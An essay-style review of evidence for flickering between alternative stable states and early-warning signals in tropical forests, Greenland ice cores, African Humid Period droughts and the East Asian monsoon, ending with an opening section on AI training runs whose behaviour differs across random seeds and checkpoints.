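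*Hydroclimatic adaptation critical to the resilience of tropical forests* compares average tree cover in 2000–2002 and 2017–2019 for a million pixels each in South America and Africa, and treats the levels of tree cover that changed least as stable. This is better than assuming that common levels of tree cover are stable. But a system near a saddle also changes slowly, so little change over 17 years doesn't prove stability. The comparison also misses any patch that changed and recovered in between.

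Experiments can test stability more directly. Land managers could keep fire out of part of a savanna until trees close over it, then let the usual fires return. If the protected part stays forest while neighbouring land stays savanna for many tree generations, both states are probably stable under the same conditions. If it opens up again, the forest depended on keeping fire out. But trees grow slowly, so a forest that would eventually revert may look stable for decades.

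Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *Inferring alternative ecosystem states with field survey data*, also regard controlled experiments as the gold standard, but acknowledge that they take a long time. They propose a framework for learning more from surveys that sample each site once. It covers where to sample, what to measure, which environmental conditions to record, and how to test for alternative states, identify the drivers and infer the mechanism behind them. For tropical trees, field plots would avoid the rounding in the MODIS training data, and better records of soil and past land use would reduce the chance of mistaking different environments for different states. But a one-time survey still can't show which way a patch is changing.

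Flickering in forests may be hard to detect even with long-term monitoring. In the earlier example, savanna lasts 200 years on average and forest 600. Over a 20-year record, about one patch in 600 would change state and then change back. A satellite following a million patches would record about 1,700 of these reversals. But an error that made 1% of patches seem to change and recover would add about 10,000 false reversals, and logging followed by regrowth would add more.

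## Greenland ice cores and the "flickering switch"

Twenty years of satellite images are too short a record to show a forest changing back and forth, but the ice in central Greenland preserves more than 100,000 years of snowfall. In *The 'flickering switch' of late Pleistocene climate change* (1993), Taylor, Lamorey and colleagues ran an electric current through a new ice core. They found that near some large climate changes, the ice alternated between conducting well and hardly conducting at all.

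### An electric current through the ice

Cox (2005), in *Climate Crash*, describes Kendrick Taylor taking these measurements in a trench under the snow, soon after the drillers brought the core up. The core came from the American GISP2 project. A European team was drilling another core, GRIP, about 20 miles away.

Taylor, Hammer and colleagues (1993) explain in *Electrical conductivity measurements from the GISP2 and GRIP Greenland ice cores* why ice from cold, dusty periods conducts much less than ice from milder ones. Nitric and sulphuric acid in snow supply the protons that carry current through ice, but carbonate in wind-blown dust neutralises these acids. Conductivity is therefore a proxy for the dust in the air. Its great advantage is detail, because the readings were a millimetre apart, while the chemical measurements on the same core averaged 20 centimetres of ice.

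Taylor and colleagues found fluctuations lasting from less than 5 to 20 years. Some occurred at the start of the Bølling warming, about 14,700 years ago, and others around the Younger Dryas, a cold period that lasted from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago. Conductivity could change more than a hundredfold within a few years, and it jumped up and down several times before settling. The team inferred that the dust in the atmosphere was flickering between "two preferred states", which would require the winds to reorganise extremely fast.

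### Small changes in dust, large changes in current

Barker (2005), in *The ‘flickering switch’ of late Pleistocene climate change revisited*, argues that most of these flickers probably reflect the way ice conducts electricity rather than large changes in climate. Suppose a layer of ice contains 10 units of acid. If dust neutralises 4 units one year and 4.99 the next, the remaining acid falls by about a sixth, from 6 units to 5.01. If dust neutralises 9 units and then 9.99, the same increase in dust cuts the remaining acid a hundredfold, from 1 unit to 0.01.

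Barker estimated the balance of acids and bases from published chemical measurements of the GISP2 core. Where the conductivity flickered, the chemistry changed more smoothly, and the flickers appeared as the ice passed from alkaline to acidic or back. During one mild period, the conductivity flickered throughout a long stretch when the ice stayed close to neutral and its chemistry hardly changed. The chemistry samples were 20 centimetres long and might have smoothed out real swings, but the conductivity still changed by a factor of a hundred when Barker averaged it over the same length.

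The most promising flickers are four peaks in conductivity just before the Bølling warming, each lasting 5 to 10 years and spaced about 30 to 35 years apart. They appear in both cores, so they are not damage to one of them, and they come before the temperature proxy rises. In three of the four, however, calcium and light-scattering measurements indicate more dust in the air, whereas a brief shift to a milder climate should have reduced it. Sulphate also rose in several of the peaks, so Barker suggests that volcanic eruptions supplied both acid and ash, though it is unclear why eruptions would come so regularly. Taylor, Alley and colleagues (1997), in *Electrical measurements on the Greenland Ice Sheet Project 2 Core*, also report that volcanic acid raises conductivity and that ammonium from fires lowers it.

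Two levels of conductivity are therefore weak evidence for two climate states. Similarly, gaps in satellite estimates of tree cover may partly come from the measuring method. Barker does not dispute that the climate could change very fast. During one warming, calcium in the GRIP core fell in two steps that took only five years in total.

### Dansgaard–Oeschger events

Better evidence for two states comes from oxygen isotopes. A small share of water molecules contain oxygen-18, which is heavier than the usual oxygen-16. The heavier molecules condense more readily, so air loses them first as it cools on its way to Greenland, and the snow that falls in colder conditions contains fewer of them. Researchers report the result as

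δ¹⁸O = (R / R₀ − 1) × 1000

where R is the ratio of oxygen-18 to oxygen-16 in the ice and R₀ is the ratio in a standard sample of water. The values in glacial ice from NGRIP, a third core drilled 325 kilometres from GRIP, mostly lie between about −45 and −36, and the less negative ones indicate milder conditions. The thermometer is imperfect, because the values also depend on the temperature of the sea where the water evaporated and on the season in which most of the snow fell.

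During the last ice age, from about 120,000 to 10,000 years ago, the isotope values rose abruptly at least twenty times. Climate scientists call these warmings and the mild periods that followed them Dansgaard–Oeschger events, or D–O events, after two pioneers of ice-core research. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *A climatic roller coaster* (2002), each began with a warming of 6–10°C within about a decade. Greenland then cooled gradually over centuries or millennia, often with a final sudden drop to the cold state. Researchers usually attribute the events to changes in the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, but they disagree about what triggered those changes.

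The number of events depends on how they are defined. *The recurrence time of Dansgaard-Oeschger events* averages the isotope record over 30 years and uses one threshold for rises and another for falls, so that small wobbles around a single threshold don't count as events. This rule yields several more events than the original list, which researchers compiled by eye, and splits event 2 into two.

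### How many states the climate had

If D–O events were switches between two stable states, the isotope values should cluster around two levels. Livina and colleagues tested this by applying their potential analysis to the last 60,000 years of the GRIP and NGRIP records, with one value every 20 years and sliding windows of up to 20,000 years.

The records mostly showed two states between 60,000 and 25,000 years ago. By about 25,000 years ago, shortly before the ice sheets reached their greatest extent, only one remained. A second state returned in both records only around 12,000 years ago, for most window lengths. Windows that contained only the last 10,000 years or so, the current warm period called the Holocene, again showed one state. The drop from two states to one also appeared in calcium from the GRIP core, which has a value for every year.

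The drop from two detected states to one is fairly convincing, because it appeared with windows anywhere from 10,000 to 20,000 years long. But D–O events came about 2,800 years apart on average, so a 20,000-year window contains about seven, roughly the number the method needed to work reliably on artificial data, and a 10,000-year window contains only three or four. Windows this long are also too wide to date the change to within a few centuries. The number of detected states sometimes fell to one even during the two-state period, when a long, steady cooling such as the one from 55,000 to 50,000 years ago filled much of the window.

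Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, checked the result differently, because two peaks in one proxy might be an artefact of reducing a complicated climate to a single number. They described the climate at each moment by four isotope values, taken 20 years apart, and compared the resulting points with the single cluster expected from a one-state system. The points clearly didn't fit a single cluster before 22,000 years ago, but nearly did afterwards.

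Cimatoribus and colleagues point out that both valleys might still have existed, but that the random disturbances had become too weak to move the climate between them. Livina and colleagues prefer the explanation that the mild state lost its stability as the ice sheets grew. In that case, the mild conditions of D–O event 2, about 23,400 years ago, would have been unstable, and the climate was bound to return to the cold state.

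### What made the climate jump

Potential analysis can't show why the climate switched, because it assumes from the start that noise was responsible. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, tested this assumption by looking for critical slowing down. Near the floor of a valley, the potential is roughly αx²/2, where x is the distance from the floor and α is the curvature. For additive noise of strength σ, theory gives

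variance = σ²/(2α)

correlation time = 1/α

The correlation time is roughly how long the effect of a disturbance lasts. As a tipping point nears, α falls towards zero, and the variance and correlation time both grow. The ratio of variance to correlation time is σ²/2, which depends only on the noise. Ditlevsen and Johnsen therefore argue that rising autocorrelation without rising variance is not a sign of an approaching tipping point. It could be one only if the noise weakened at the rate needed to keep the variance from rising.

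Researchers examined 17 Dansgaard–Oeschger warmings in the NGRIP core and found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of them. The waiting times between events also fit an exponential distribution, as expected if each jump is a chance escape from a stable state. They concluded that noise alone had caused the jumps, which would make the next one unpredictable until it was about to happen. However, they also showed that a real rise in autocorrelation is hard to detect in a window of limited length, so their failure to find one doesn't exclude a tipping point as firmly as they claimed.

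Noise and a weak cycle might also have triggered the warm events together. Andrey Ganopolski and Stefan Rahmstorf simulated the glacial ocean with random variations in the fresh water entering the North Atlantic, plus a very weak cycle of about 1,500 years. The simulation produced warm events much like the real ones. Physics Today's *Did environmental “noise” trigger* (2002) describes this mechanism, called stochastic resonance, as noise increasing the influence of a weak signal. Random variations are more likely to push the ocean over the threshold when the cycle has already brought it closer. Rahmstorf (2003) says this also explains why some cycles pass without an event.

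A weak cycle can strongly affect when jumps happen. In the two-valley example used earlier for residence times, a cycle that tilted the landscape back and forth by 0.1 would make a jump out of the left valley about 22 times as likely at the most favorable point in the cycle as at the least favorable, even though it would never come close to removing the valley. When Cimatoribus and colleagues simulated this case, variance and autocorrelation rose before some jumps but not others. A forecaster would therefore get a warning only some of the time, though an average over many events should show one.

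In Ganopolski and Rahmstorf's model, the warm mode of the ocean was slightly unstable, so the ocean always returned to the cold mode by itself. If the model is right, D–O events were not switches between two stable states, and so were not flickering in the strict sense.

### Averaging over the events

Cimatoribus and colleagues also used the NGRIP core, but concluded that the cold climate had approached a tipping point before it jumped. They lined up events 2 to 16 by their starting dates and calculated variance, autocorrelation and another measure of how slowly fluctuations die away in 250-year windows. Averaged over the events, all three rose moderately between about 1,800 and 250 years before the warming. They estimate that trends this strong would appear by chance about 1% of the time, but warn that the real uncertainty may be larger.

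They say that Ditlevsen and Johnsen missed the signal because they did not analyse the average, although the earlier paper's plots include one. An average can reveal a weak signal that noise hides in single events. But this average would make a poor alarm, because all three indicators fell again in the last few centuries before the warming, and variance began to fall about 700 years before it.

The choice of data also leaves some doubt, because the stretch before each event could begin as early as 100 years after the previous warming and so include the previous mild period and the return to cold. If mild and cold periods differed in their variability, the indicators could rise or fall without any change in the stability of the cold state. Choosing stretches because they end in a jump is less likely to explain the rise, since it tends to raise the indicators right before the jump, but here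 they were falling at that point.

The ocean, sea ice and atmosphere may instead have formed a cycle that needed neither noise nor an outside driver, as plants and phosphorus may do in Botshol. *A detailed analysis of the origin of deep-decoupling oscillations* (2024) studies one candidate cycle, involving mixing between the surface and the deep ocean. According to Cimatoribus and colleagues, such a cycle generally gives no early warning, because the system's stability doesn't change during the cycle. If the cycle were regular, forecasters could still predict the next warming from the date of the last, but the real warmings came too irregularly for that to be much use.

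In 2010, Ditlevsen and Johnsen wrote that the climate models of the time did not reproduce these jumps under glacial conditions. *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (2025), however, cites recent studies of models that produce similar oscillations, including one on how carbon dioxide levels affect whether they occur.

### Using volcanoes as a test

Later tests of variance and autocorrelation have given conflicting results. Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, reports that studies of fluctuations lasting several decades found significant warnings before a substantial number of the events. One of these studies was *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015). Recent work on a newer core, EGRIP, found instead that decade-to-decade variability decreased.

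Lohmann tried to measure slowing down directly by looking at how the climate recovered from volcanic eruptions. Sulphur in the NGRIP core marks 780 large eruptions between 60,000 and 11,700 years ago, each leaving at least about half as much sulphur as Tambora did in 1815. Lohmann discarded 34 that occurred during the abrupt transitions and divided each cold and each mild period into three equal parts. Averaging the response to many eruptions in each part cancels most of the fluctuations unrelated to volcanoes. If the climate was losing stability within a period, later eruptions should have had larger or longer-lasting effects than earlier ones.

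Eight measurements from the core, including isotopes, dust and annual layer thickness, did not show a larger response or a slower recovery before the warmings, but some of the most important ones showed both before the coolings. The mild state therefore seems to have weakened before it ended, while the cold state seems to have ended without its recovery slowing first.

This is better evidence than rising variance because it doesn't depend on the background noise staying the same. But it describes an average over 22 cycles, so it can't rule out slowing down before a few of the warmings. Lohmann also calculated the usual indicators for the same data. Nearly all the measurements showed the expected changes before both warmings and coolings, though only with weak confidence before the warmings. Many showed these changes without slower recovery from eruptions, and others showed slower recovery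 without these changes, so an indicator from a single proxy can be misleading.

Another reason for caution is that climate records have long memory, meaning that measurements far apart in time are still correlated. Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue (2026), in *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series*, describe this memory with the Hurst exponent, H. A value of 0.5 means no memory, and values closer to 1 mean more. At H = 0.8, neighbouring measurements have a correlation of about 0.52, and measurements 100 steps apart still have a correlation of about 0.08. In a simple autoregressive series with the same correlation between neighbours, the correlation after 100 steps would be almost zero. Long memory produces slow drifts that are easy to mistake for a loss of stability.

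Their method estimates whether H increased over a record while allowing the variance and the average to change too. It detected no convincing increase in autocorrelation before D–O events, but its power depends on the length of the record. When H rose from 0.6 to 0.7 in simulated series, the estimates rose in 92% of series with 1,000 points and 73% of those with 200, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The method could therefore miss a modest loss of stability during a short cold period.

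### The last centuries of the Younger Dryas

The alternations late in the Younger Dryas look more like a warning, because they came just before the lasting warmth of the Holocene. *Rapid oceanic and atmospheric changes at the end of the Younger Dryas* (Bakke, Lie and colleagues, 2009) compared sediment from Lake Kråkenes in western Norway with a core from the seabed of the Nordic Seas. The titanium in the lake sediment reflects how much rock a glacier above the lake wore away. The sediment is detailed enough to show changes within a year, so any mixing of layers should be a smaller problem than in Lake Erhai.

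The University of Bergen describes the early Younger Dryas at Kråkenes as steadily cold. The climate began to alternate between warmer and colder conditions only after a volcanic eruption left a layer of ash in the lake about 12,120 years ago. Bakke and colleagues found that surface water in the Nordic Seas repeatedly warmed from about 3°C to between 6 and 9°C. Their paper, *Rapid oceanic and atmospheric changes during the Younger Dryas cold period* (2009), reports that the glacier rapidly alternated between growing and melting, while the sea alternated between ice cover and inflows of warm, salty Atlantic water. Jostein Bakke said in a news release from the Bjerknes Centre for Climate Research that the size and speed of these changes had surprised the team.

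These records are better evidence of a flickering climate than the conductivity of the ice because they combine sea temperatures, salinity and the behaviour of a glacier. Their timing is still somewhat uncertain, since the first and largest warm peak in the sea appears about 100 years after the corresponding change in the lake, which could be a real delay or a dating error.

Bakke and colleagues suggest that the sea ice broke up from time to time, which let the westerly winds shift and carry more heat from the ocean. The warmth melted ice, and the fresh meltwater helped new sea ice form. In this explanation each condition leads to the other, so the switching could be a cycle rather than noise pushing the climate between two stable states. The switching could still have been a sign of coming change if warmer water was making the sea ice easier to break up, but the number of alternations wouldn't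 show how close the Holocene was.

### Warning or normal behaviour

D–O events were too common to have warned of the end of the ice age. They occurred at least twenty times over roughly 100,000 years, so treating each one as a warning would have produced false alarms for tens of thousands of years. By Livina's count, the two-state period also ended several thousand years before deglaciation began, about 18,000 years ago. Cimatoribus and colleagues mention a gradual rise in variance before that time, but they connect it with the slow cooling towards the glacial maximum rather than with the D–O events.

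The switching may have preceded a different change, the loss of the mild state. Livina and colleagues note that the mild periods became shorter as the ice sheets grew, until the climate stayed cold. This fits the theory quite well, because a flickering system should stay in a state for shorter periods as that state loses stability. But an observer 25,000 years ago, seeing the climate settle in the cold state, would have had no reason to expect the Holocene.

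In the late Younger Dryas, a steady cold period gave way to about four centuries of alternation and then lasting warmth, which is the sequence expected if flickering is a warning. But this is a single case, and researchers examined it knowing how it ended. Equally detailed records of earlier cold periods would show whether such alternations usually began shortly before a warming or could occur at any time.

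Every D–O event began with a jump and ended in renewed cold, so even a reliable warning of a jump would not have shown that this one would last. It may have lasted because the ice sheets had already shrunk considerably by the Younger Dryas. Livina and colleagues suggest that with so little ice, the Atlantic climate had only the warm state left. They also suggest that meltwater caused a sudden cooling about 8,200 years ago, from which the climate was bound to recover.

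## Droughts before the end of the African Humid Period, and a comparison with the Asian monsoon

Unlike the end of the Younger Dryas, northern Africa's shift from wet to dry has happened many times. Mud from Chew Bahir, a dried-up lake basin in southern Ethiopia, covers about 620,000 years of these changes, so researchers can check whether the same pattern came before more than one of them. In *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)*, Trauth, Asrat and colleagues (2024) report flickering in this record. They describe a series of short droughts before the most recent change, about 5,500 years ago, and similar fluctuations around several older ones.

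### When the Sahara was green

During the African Humid Period, from about 15,000 to 5,000 years ago, much of the Sahara had grassland, open forest and lakes. A wobble in the Earth's rotation, which repeats about every 23,000 years, gave the northern hemisphere more sunlight in summer. This strengthened the monsoon, the seasonal wind that carries rain inland. Between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, summer sunlight fell by 7–8%. Summer sunlight is an unusually good driver to study because astronomers can calculate it and the African climate cannot affect it.

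The rain declined much faster than the sunlight. According to Trauth and colleagues, the change may have taken less than 200 years in western Africa and up to 1,000 in the east. The usual explanation is a feedback between plants and rain. Plants are darker than sand, so they absorb more sunlight, which draws in more monsoon air. They also return moisture to the air. If this feedback is strong enough, a green Sahara and a desert could both be stable under the same sunlight.

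Other explanations remain possible. *Simulating the transient evolution and abrupt change of Northern Africa atmosphere-ocean-terrestrial ecosystem*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, describes a simulation in which vegetation in the southern Sahara collapsed about 5,000 years ago while local rainfall declined much more gradually. The plants may simply have reached the limit of the drought they could survive. *Rapid termination of the African Humid Period triggered by northern high-latitude cooling* attributes the sudden end of the period to cooling at high northern latitudes.

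Dallmeyer, Claussen and colleagues describe the African Humid Period as ending earlier in the north than in the south and earlier in the east than in the west, abruptly in some records and gradually in others. Eastern Africa, where Chew Bahir lies, had a particularly complicated history. In *A multi-model approach to the spatial and temporal characterization*, Gosling, Chevalier and colleagues (2025) found that the region's wettest conditions began only about 9,000 years ago.

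### Fourteen droughts in the mud

Trauth and colleagues drilled six short cores at Chew Bahir in 2009 and 2010 and two much longer ones in 2014, the deeper reaching 279 metres. They use high potassium as a proxy for drought, because clay minerals in the mud took up potassium as the lake shrank and its water became saltier and more alkaline.

For the end of the humid period, they used a single short core from the edge of the basin, where mud built up faster. A scanner measured its potassium every half-centimetre. They place the start of the drying, about 6,400 years ago, at a depth of 4.30 metres and its end, about 5,100 years ago, at 3.71 metres. Those 59 centimetres took 1,300 years to settle, so the readings are about 11 years apart on average. A 20-year drought would appear in only about two readings.

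The climate was steadily wet until about 8,000 years ago. At least fourteen droughts followed, each lasting 20 to 80 years, at intervals of 160 ± 40 years. After about 6,000 years ago, there were also seven very wet periods of similar length and spacing. The climate then settled into a steady dry state. Fourteen droughts at 160-year intervals span about 2,100 years, so the droughts must have begun long before the average climate started to change.

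The dates of the drying come from fitting a line that is flat, then slopes, then is flat again. *Flickering before tipping*, published by Springer Nature Research Communities, reports that an earlier analysis gave a transition of about 885 years. In it, Trauth says the team at first doubted whether the droughts were real and did not pursue them until the longer cores showed something similar.

### How a recurrence plot works

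The team mainly used recurrence plots, which show when a system returned to an earlier condition. They converted the potassium record to one value every ten years, then described the climate at each moment by three values, 40 years apart, instead of one. This distinguishes a lake that is drying out from one that is filling up, even when both are at the same level.

The next step is to calculate how much every moment differs from every other. With the usual straight-line distance, the difference between moments i and j is

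d(i, j) = √[(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₄ − xⱼ₊₄)² + (xᵢ₊₈ − xⱼ₊₈)²]

where x is the potassium value and the subscripts count ten-year steps. The researcher draws a square with time along both sides and puts a black dot at every point (i, j) where the distance is below a chosen threshold. For 6,000 years of data, this takes about 360,000 comparisons.

A steady climate produces a solid black block because every moment resembles every other. A rare extreme leaves a white stripe. A repeated sequence of events forms a diagonal line of dots. For example, if the climate from 7,500 years ago onwards changed in much the same way as it had from 7,660 years ago, each moment in the later sequence would match one 160 years earlier. These matches would form a line parallel to the main diagonal. A regular 160-year cycle produces many such lines, 160 years apart.

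Trauth and colleagues also calculated two measures in 500-year windows. The recurrence rate is the proportion of the square that is black, and determinism is the proportion of black dots that lie in diagonal lines at least ten dots long. Ten dots cover 90 years, and each dot describes 80 years, so a ten-dot line means that two stretches of about 170 years were alike. A stretch of that length is little more than one drought cycle, and a 500-year window contains only about three cycles.

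The plot for Chew Bahir has two large blocks that meet at about 5,500 years ago. Diagonal lines appear between about 8,000 and 5,500 years ago, which Trauth and colleagues take as a sign of "cyclic recurrence of droughts". Determinism was even higher in the steady periods before and after, because a solid black block is full of diagonals. Determinism therefore measures predictability rather than switching. The diagonals are good evidence that the droughts recurred, but they don't show that the climate entered a second stable state in each drought, since a swinging pendulum also produces clear diagonals and has only one resting point.

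### Too regular for chance crossings

The spacing of the droughts is a problem for the idea that noise caused them. As with the simulated lake, stays that end by chance usually follow an exponential distribution, so their standard deviation equals their average. The interval from the start of one drought to the start of the next consists of one dry stay and one wet stay. If these average D and W years and are independent, then

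average interval = D + W

standard deviation = √(D² + W²)

Random switching would give the intervals a standard deviation of at least 71% of their average, with the minimum reached when droughts and wet spells have the same average length. If droughts averaged 50 years and wet spells 110, the intervals would average 160 years with a standard deviation of 121. If the ±40 years at Chew Bahir is a standard deviation, it is only 25% of the average. Random switching would rarely produce thirteen intervals this regular. A weakening wet state should make the intervals even less regular, because the average lengths of droughts and wet spells would change over time.

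Some of this regularity may come from the method. Two droughts close together could merge in the mud, and someone picking out droughts from a noisy curve might skip the smaller ones. Both would remove short intervals. But if every interval lasted at least 50 years and the time beyond 50 years were exponentially distributed, intervals averaging 160 years would still have a standard deviation of about 110 years.

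A regular cycle, arising within the climate or driven from outside it, is therefore at least as plausible as flickering. Noise and a weak cycle could also act together, as in one explanation of Greenland's abrupt warmings, and there could still be two stable states. The climate should then sometimes skip one or two cycles, leaving gaps of about 320 or 480 years. If droughts grew longer and wet spells shorter over time, that would also suggest a weakening wet state, but Trauth and colleagues give one range for all the droughts and do not report such a trend.

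Even if the droughts followed a cycle, they could have been a useful warning. A weak 160-year rhythm might always be present but affect the lake noticeably only when rainfall is close to some threshold. The start of regular droughts would then show that the threshold was near, but not how near, since the droughts at Chew Bahir continued for two thousand years.

Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained neural networks to recognise flickering in simulated series. The networks classified the Chew Bahir record as flickering before its shift to a dry climate. They also did much better than variance at telling simulated flickering from a temporary burst of noise. However, the tests did not include a regular cycle, so the networks might misclassify one as flickering.

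The driver also changed in every simulated series with flickering and stayed constant in every series without it. The networks could therefore have learned to detect a drifting average rather than flickering, and the Chew Bahir record has a drifting average. Running them on a simulated one-state climate with a 160-year cycle and a gradual drying trend would test both possibilities.

### The case for two states

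The strongest sign of two states in the core is the wet periods near the end. About 5,900 years ago, when the average climate was already becoming drier, potassium briefly returned to its humid-period level. We would expect this if the wet state still existed and the climate could still reach it, but a large enough fluctuation around a single drying state could produce the same result.

The main text does not report a dip test or a potential analysis. Applying either to the whole period from 9,000 to 3,000 years ago would not be enough to show flickering, because a single shift from wet to dry also produces two peaks in the distribution of values. The test would have to cover only the period of repeated droughts and allow for the drying trend within it.

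Potassium may also exaggerate the changes in rainfall. During the humid period, the lake was so full that it overflowed into the neighbouring Turkana basin, and the outflow carried salt away. A modest drop in rainfall could have stopped the overflow, letting salt build up and making the water much saltier. The two levels of potassium might then reflect whether the lake was overflowing rather than two different climates, much as small changes in dust caused huge jumps in the conductivity of Greenland ice.

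Trauth and colleagues point to a core from off the Nile delta that records droughts of similar length and spacing, which makes it less likely that the droughts are peculiar to one lake. The Nile gets much of its water from highlands close to Chew Bahir, but its droughts came about 1,550 years earlier, so they can't be the same events unless the dating is badly wrong.

### A simulated Sahara and an older drying

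Trauth and colleagues also compared the core with the climate model HadCM3. Hopcroft and Valdes (2021), in *Paleoclimate-conditioning reveals a North Africa land–atmosphere tipping point*, had run four versions of it through the past 10,000 years. Only one produced sudden drops in Saharan rainfall, about 7,700, 6,600 and 6,100 years ago. In this version, they had changed both how rain clouds form and how plants respond to dry soil, partly to match the climate of 6,000 years ago. They interpreted the first drop as flickering before the final collapse. The variance of plant cover also rose beforehand in this version, but not in the other three.

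This supports the idea that the plant–rain feedback can produce two states, but the result depends heavily on the model's settings. The match with Chew Bahir is also looser than it seems. Trauth and colleagues found diagonals about 150 years apart in the recurrence plot of simulated rainfall, close to the 160 years in the core. But the sudden drops Hopcroft and Valdes reported are 1,100 and 500 years apart, so the 150-year rhythm must be something other than those drops. The drops occurred in the north-western Sahara, whose centre is some 5,000 kilometres from Chew Bahir, and Hopcroft and Valdes describe the drying further east and south as more gradual.

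The simulation included past volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's brightness, so a rhythm in either could in principle have affected both the model and the real lake. Trauth and colleagues say these influences do not change the simulation much over northern Africa. A recurrence plot of a run without them would show whether the 150-year spacing remains.

Flickering may also occur in another model, from the Max Planck Institute. In *How abruptly did the Holocene Green Sahara end?*, Claussen, Dallmeyer and colleagues (2026) measured how sudden the change was in a simulation with this model and in dust and pollen records. Their *Reply to Review #1* reports that plant cover in one part of the simulated Sahara began to flicker before its main change, but they call this work in progress. They also compared two runs with different starting conditions and eruptions. Plant cover differed only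 over very short periods, so they attribute the long-term change mainly to the Earth's orbit. Noise may have caused the fluctuations in their model but seems to have had little effect on when the Sahara dried.

The best evidence that the droughts were real comes from an older part of the Chew Bahir record. A transition between about 380,200 and 378,400 years ago looks almost the same as the one at the end of the African Humid Period, with recurring droughts and a similar recurrence plot. It comes from a different core, drilled and scanned with different equipment. Trauth and colleagues also cite it against the argument in *Humans as Agents in the Termination of the African Humid Period* (2017) that people influenced the more recent drying, because the region had no large human populations during the earlier transition.

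Trauth mentions ten more similar transitions, for a total of twelve. That is much better evidence than the single case of the Younger Dryas, but the team found the fluctuations by looking at transitions, so the record has the same weakness as the evidence from collapsed lakes. The Earth went through about 27 of the 23,000-year cycles in 620,000 years, and some may have included a series of droughts with no lasting change. Estimating the rate of false alarms would require marking every series of droughts without looking at what came next, then counting how many preceded a lasting shift.

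### Cave records of the East Asian monsoon

Researchers have tested for two states more directly in the East Asian summer monsoon, which also follows the 23,000-year cycle. Thomas, Kwasniok and colleagues (2015), in *Early warnings and missed alarms for abrupt monsoon transitions*, studied oxygen isotopes in stalagmites from two Chinese caves, Sanbao and Hulu. The isotopes indicate whether the monsoon was strong or weak, although researchers disagree about how far the isotopes reflect the amount of rain rather than its source. The Sanbao record covers the period from 224,000 to 128,000 years ago with 1,288 values, about one every 75 years.

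The values have two peaks, and a dip test rejected a single peak (p = 0.0063). This isn't strong evidence of two stable states. The p-value is too small because neighbouring values are not independent. A monsoon that responded smoothly to sunlight could also have two peaks, because a quantity that follows a smooth wave spends a third of its time in the highest quarter of its range and another third in the lowest quarter. Thomas and colleagues rely more on the fact that the monsoon changed abruptly while the sunlight changed gradually.

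They also fitted a model that could distinguish flickering from changes that the driver had forced. It extends the potential used for the simulated lake:

V(x, t) = U(x) + γI(t)x

U is a fixed landscape that can have one or two valleys, I is summer sunlight, and γ sets how strongly sunlight tilts the landscape. If γ is zero, the landscape never changes and only noise can move the monsoon between valleys. If γ is large, sunlight removes each valley in turn and forces the monsoon to move. A small γ would let noise and sunlight act together.

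The data favoured a large γ. In a comparison that used only how often each value occurred, the log-likelihood rose from −2,149.1 without sunlight to −1,943.2 with it. By the BIC, the criterion used earlier for counting peaks in tree cover, this is an advantage of about 405 points for one extra parameter. But this comparison treated the values as independent. When a second comparison took their order into account, the log-likelihood rose only from −353.6 to −346.6, an advantage of about 7 points, which still favours the model with sunlight but much less decisively.

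In the fitted model, both states exist at the same time only around the middle of each cycle, too briefly for noise to cause much switching. The large monsoon shifts would then not be flickering, even though they went back and forth between two states. Past Global Changes, a research network, uses the Sanbao record as a case study of multiple stable states and describes visits to several such states as a kind of flickering. But repeated shifts between two states are not flickering if the driver causes each one.

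If the monsoon did lose stability before each shift, it should also have recovered more slowly from disturbances. Thomas and colleagues looked for rising autocorrelation and variance in six periods before shifts in the Sanbao record. They counted a warning only if both trends were stronger than in 90% of randomly shuffled copies of the data. Only the last period, before a shift about 129,000 years ago near the end of an ice age, met this standard. The Hulu Cave record showed similar increases.

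The one success in six periods may be partly luck. If chance rises in the two indicators always coincided, the probability of at least one false warning in six periods would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If the indicators were independent, it would be about 6%. The true figure is probably in between. The record from a second cave makes an error in one stalagmite an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a chance trend in the monsoon itself, because both caves record the same period of climate.

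Thomas and colleagues call the other five cases "missed alarms". They ran their fitted model 100 times and found no consistent warnings in those runs either, even though the model's shifts were true tipping points. Warnings became consistent only when they halved the noise, and the trend in autocorrelation weakened when they took samples further apart. The missing warnings therefore don't disprove a tipping point, though they would also be expected if there were none.

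They suggest that the last shift had a warning because the monsoon stayed weak for about 6,500 years after sunlight began to favour a strong one, which gave the valley time to flatten slowly. This explanation is reasonable, but their model can't confirm it because it did not reproduce the delay.

Short droughts like those at Chew Bahir would be hard to recognise in the Sanbao record, since each would usually appear in one measurement at most. The Chew Bahir record is detailed enough for a similar comparison between a model in which noise moves the climate between two states and one in which a 160-year cycle acts on a single state that gradually becomes drier. The University of Potsdam's *New Paper on “Early warning signals”* gives the location of the full data and code, so other teams could try this without drilling a new core.

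## AI behaviours that appear in only some training runs or checkpoints

AI researchers can repeat a training run as often as their budget allows, whereas ecologists can't rerun a lake's history. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which start out as random numbers. At each training step, a program runs a small batch of examples through the model, measures its errors (the loss) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds can produce models that behave differently. Researchers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run and can test each one as a separate model.

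Only tests of successive checkpoints from one run can show flickering, because they follow a single system over time, like watching one lake for years. Testing the final models from many seeds is like visiting many lakes once each.

### Two hundred runs of the same training

Researchers have long known that the random seed can matter greatly. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) reports that accuracy on a grammar test ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 among networks of one type that differed only in their seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues used enough seeds to see how such scores are distributed.

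In one task, researchers trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size with 200 different seeds, varying the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12. The smallest models all failed the test. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers or two heads, and the scores then split into a high group and a low group. Beyond that point, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped from low to high at the size where successes began to outnumber failures.

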